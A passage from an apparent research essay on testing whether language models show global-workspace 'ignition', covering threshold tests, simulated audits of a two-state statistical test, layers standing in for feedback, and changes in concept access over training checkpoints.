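They also suggest testing for competition by asking the model to hold two things in mind at once. Gurnee and colleagues did this while the model copied out a sentence. When the two tasks were to think of citrus fruits and of farm animals, both could be present at the same word. At words where one appeared among the top ten in the J-space, the other also appeared 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. When the second task was to work out $3^2 - 2$, the figure was 9%, against an expected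 29%.

Only some contents, therefore, exclude each other. The overall effect was also modest, since the answer to the sum still reached the top of the J-space somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the sum to do. According to the theory, the human workspace holds one content at a time, so these results only weakly support the same kind of competition in the model.

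Dehaene and Naccache think an even better test would be to present a stimulus exactly at threshold and look for two groups of responses across runs. This makes sense for a brain, whose spontaneous activity differs from one trial to the next, but the test needs changing for a language model.

### The same input gives the same activations

As van Rooyen points out, a frozen model is a deterministic function of its input. If a researcher showed it one borderline picture a thousand times, the J-space readings would all be the same, whether or not the model had a threshold. The random choice of each output token wouldn't change these readings, because it comes after the forward pass that processed the picture.

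Any variation must therefore come from the stimuli. The researcher could use many pictures at the same contrast or add different random specks to one picture. But some pictures are easier to recognise than others, and this can produce two groups of responses without any two-state process, as a listener's drifting threshold could.

Suppose the response to each picture follows the smooth curve $\sigma(2(s-\theta))$, where $s$ is the stimulus strength and $\theta$ is that picture's threshold. The threshold is 3 for an easy picture and 7 for a hard one.

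| Strength | Easy picture | Hard picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a strength of 5, the responses are 0.98 and 0.02. Each picture on its own produces a graded response, but with many easy and hard pictures of this kind, the histogram would have two peaks and the variance would be highest at intermediate strength, as in the vowel experiment.

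If thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the curve has slope $\beta$, the histogram at the average threshold has two peaks whenever $\beta\tau > \sqrt{2}$. With a slope of 2, a standard deviation slightly above 0.7 is enough. Random specks would have the same effect if they changed a picture's effective strength by that much.

This explanation could also account for the two groups of country names. Gurnee and colleagues chose one value of $\alpha$ for each pair of countries and compared sentences, and a sentence can make one country more likely than the other. Suppose that in every sentence the share goes from 10% to 90% over a change of 0.1 in $\alpha$. If the switch happens at $\alpha = 0.4$ in one sentence and at $\alpha = 0.6$ in another, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ their shares are 99% and 1%. The two groups may therefore add little evidence beyond the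 steep curves that Gurnee and colleagues had already measured within single sentences.

A frozen model is also easier to test than a person, because its threshold for a given picture can't drift, as a person's can with fatigue or changes in attention. The researcher can present one picture at hundreds of closely spaced strengths and plot a curve for that picture alone. In the example, plotting each picture separately would show that both curves are smooth.

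### Auditing the test before using it

The statistical models from the vowel experiment, applied unchanged, gave false two-state results for 989 of van Rooyen's 12,000 simulated graded datasets. Their graded model assumes that all items have the same threshold, so when thresholds differ widely, a two-state model fits the data better even though it is wrong.

A test adapted to language models produced no such errors on the same 12,000 datasets. It also detected two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them.

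Van Rooyen plans to test Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available language model. Each input text gives clues about a concept without naming it, and the number of clues sets the strength of the stimulus. A decoder then reads one layer of the model. The 91 concepts take the place of human participants, so a result would support conclusions about similar concepts in this model, but not about language models in general.

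The adapted test can't yet settle the question. The two states were easy to detect in all 600 two-state datasets, so the test's success rate on fainter effects is unknown. Its uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. They should contain the average of the test's own estimates 95% of the time, but did so less than 90% of the time at six of the twelve graded settings. Van Rooyen is working on a fix and reports that no confirmatory data from a language model exist yet.

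Even a reliable two-state result wouldn't establish the mechanism. Finding two groups in one layer's readings doesn't show that feedback produced them, and the statistical test only compares the models the researcher supplied.

### Layers in place of feedback

Ignition in the brain relies on feedback, which a transformer's forward pass lacks. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this needn't matter over short periods, because a feedforward network can reproduce a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers.

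The one-unit workspace shows how that could work. Let each layer carry out one round of feedback,

$$r_{k+1} = \sigma(8r_k + s - 5),$$

starting from the resting level of 0.007.

| Input $s$ | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

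The response gets steeper with depth, as it did for the blended countries. It never becomes a true jump, because at any fixed depth a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the result. A single layer with a steep curve could produce a similar response without self-amplification, so steepness alone can't show that the layers imitate feedback.

A researcher could separate the two possibilities by changing the unit's activity partway through the layers. With an input of 1, if the researcher sets the activity to 0.4, the next five layers lower it to 0.02. If the researcher sets it to 0.6, they raise it to 0.98. The outcome depends on the activity already present, which is how bistability would appear in a stack of layers. If each layer responded only to the input, both starting points would lead to the same result.

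In a language model, the equivalent would be to add a little of a concept's J-space direction at the start of the workspace layers and follow it through the later ones. Some of the addition would survive even without ignition, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. The sign of ignition would be a small difference that grows until the concept is either fully present or absent.

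Existing measurements don't show whether a trained model ignites. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP layers within the workspace range amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But they measured the size of the MLP's output, not whether it pointed in the same direction as the input, so the result could reflect broadcasting to other circuits. They also inserted concepts at a range of strengths and asked the model to report them. Switching off the 1% of workspace attention heads that best relay J-space content cut the rate of reports from 54% to 9%. This links broadcasting to reporting, but the drop doesn't show whether the inserted concept amplified itself.

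People may still disagree about whether a series of layers that imitates feedback counts as ignition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as critical, and this disagreement fits that scheme. Someone who cares about the computation could accept layers as a substitute for loops, while someone who cares about a system's intrinsic causal structure might require actual loops, whatever the curve of activity against stimulus strength looks like.

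### Following access across checkpoints

The remaining step is to repeat the test during training. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space already functioning in a model that had finished pretraining but had not been trained as an assistant. They don't know how much earlier it forms, whether it forms gradually or abruptly, or how it depends on model size.

The later training did change what entered the J-space. When a user described sanding old paint without a mask, words such as "danger" and "toxic" typically ranked high in the assistant model while it was still processing the message, but not in the pretrained model. This compares two checkpoints on the same input, like a column of the grid. It shows that training affected which contents became available, but not whether either model had a threshold.

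Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, went further in studying changes over training, using models that process both images and text. They extended the J-lens to cover a model's image-processing part as well as its language-processing part. Both lenses score the same vocabulary, so a researcher can check whether "bicycle" is readable from the image before the model reads the question, and again just before it answers.

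Huang and Wang distinguish concept accessibility from selective access. A concept is accessible if its name ranks near the top in the lens's readout of the model's activations. Access is selective if the ranking depends on the task, so that the name of the colour or the object ranks higher when the question is about it.

One study trained a model to align pictures with language and applied the lenses at successive checkpoints. Concepts became more accessible early in training, but reliable selective access developed later. A model can therefore contain readable information about a picture for some time before it reliably selects the part needed to answer a question.

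This is useful evidence about when two abilities related to a workspace develop. Selective access is closer to what workspace theory describes, because a workspace has to select what matters for the task. But a model could select the right concept by smoothly increasing that concept's activity. A gap between the two abilities during training doesn't show whether content enters the workspace abruptly in an episode, and the order in which they develop doesn't show that either one appeared suddenly. Huang and Wang use "conscious" only for functional properties and don't claim that the models have experiences.

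Their method would suit the contrast test well, because it already reads concepts from pictures at a series of checkpoints. A researcher could fade each picture from blank to full contrast, record the raw score of its concept at every level, and plot a separate curve for each picture at each checkpoint. If selective access became reliable at one checkpoint but the curves stayed smooth until a much later one, the model would have learned to choose relevant content well before it had anything like a threshold for admitting it.
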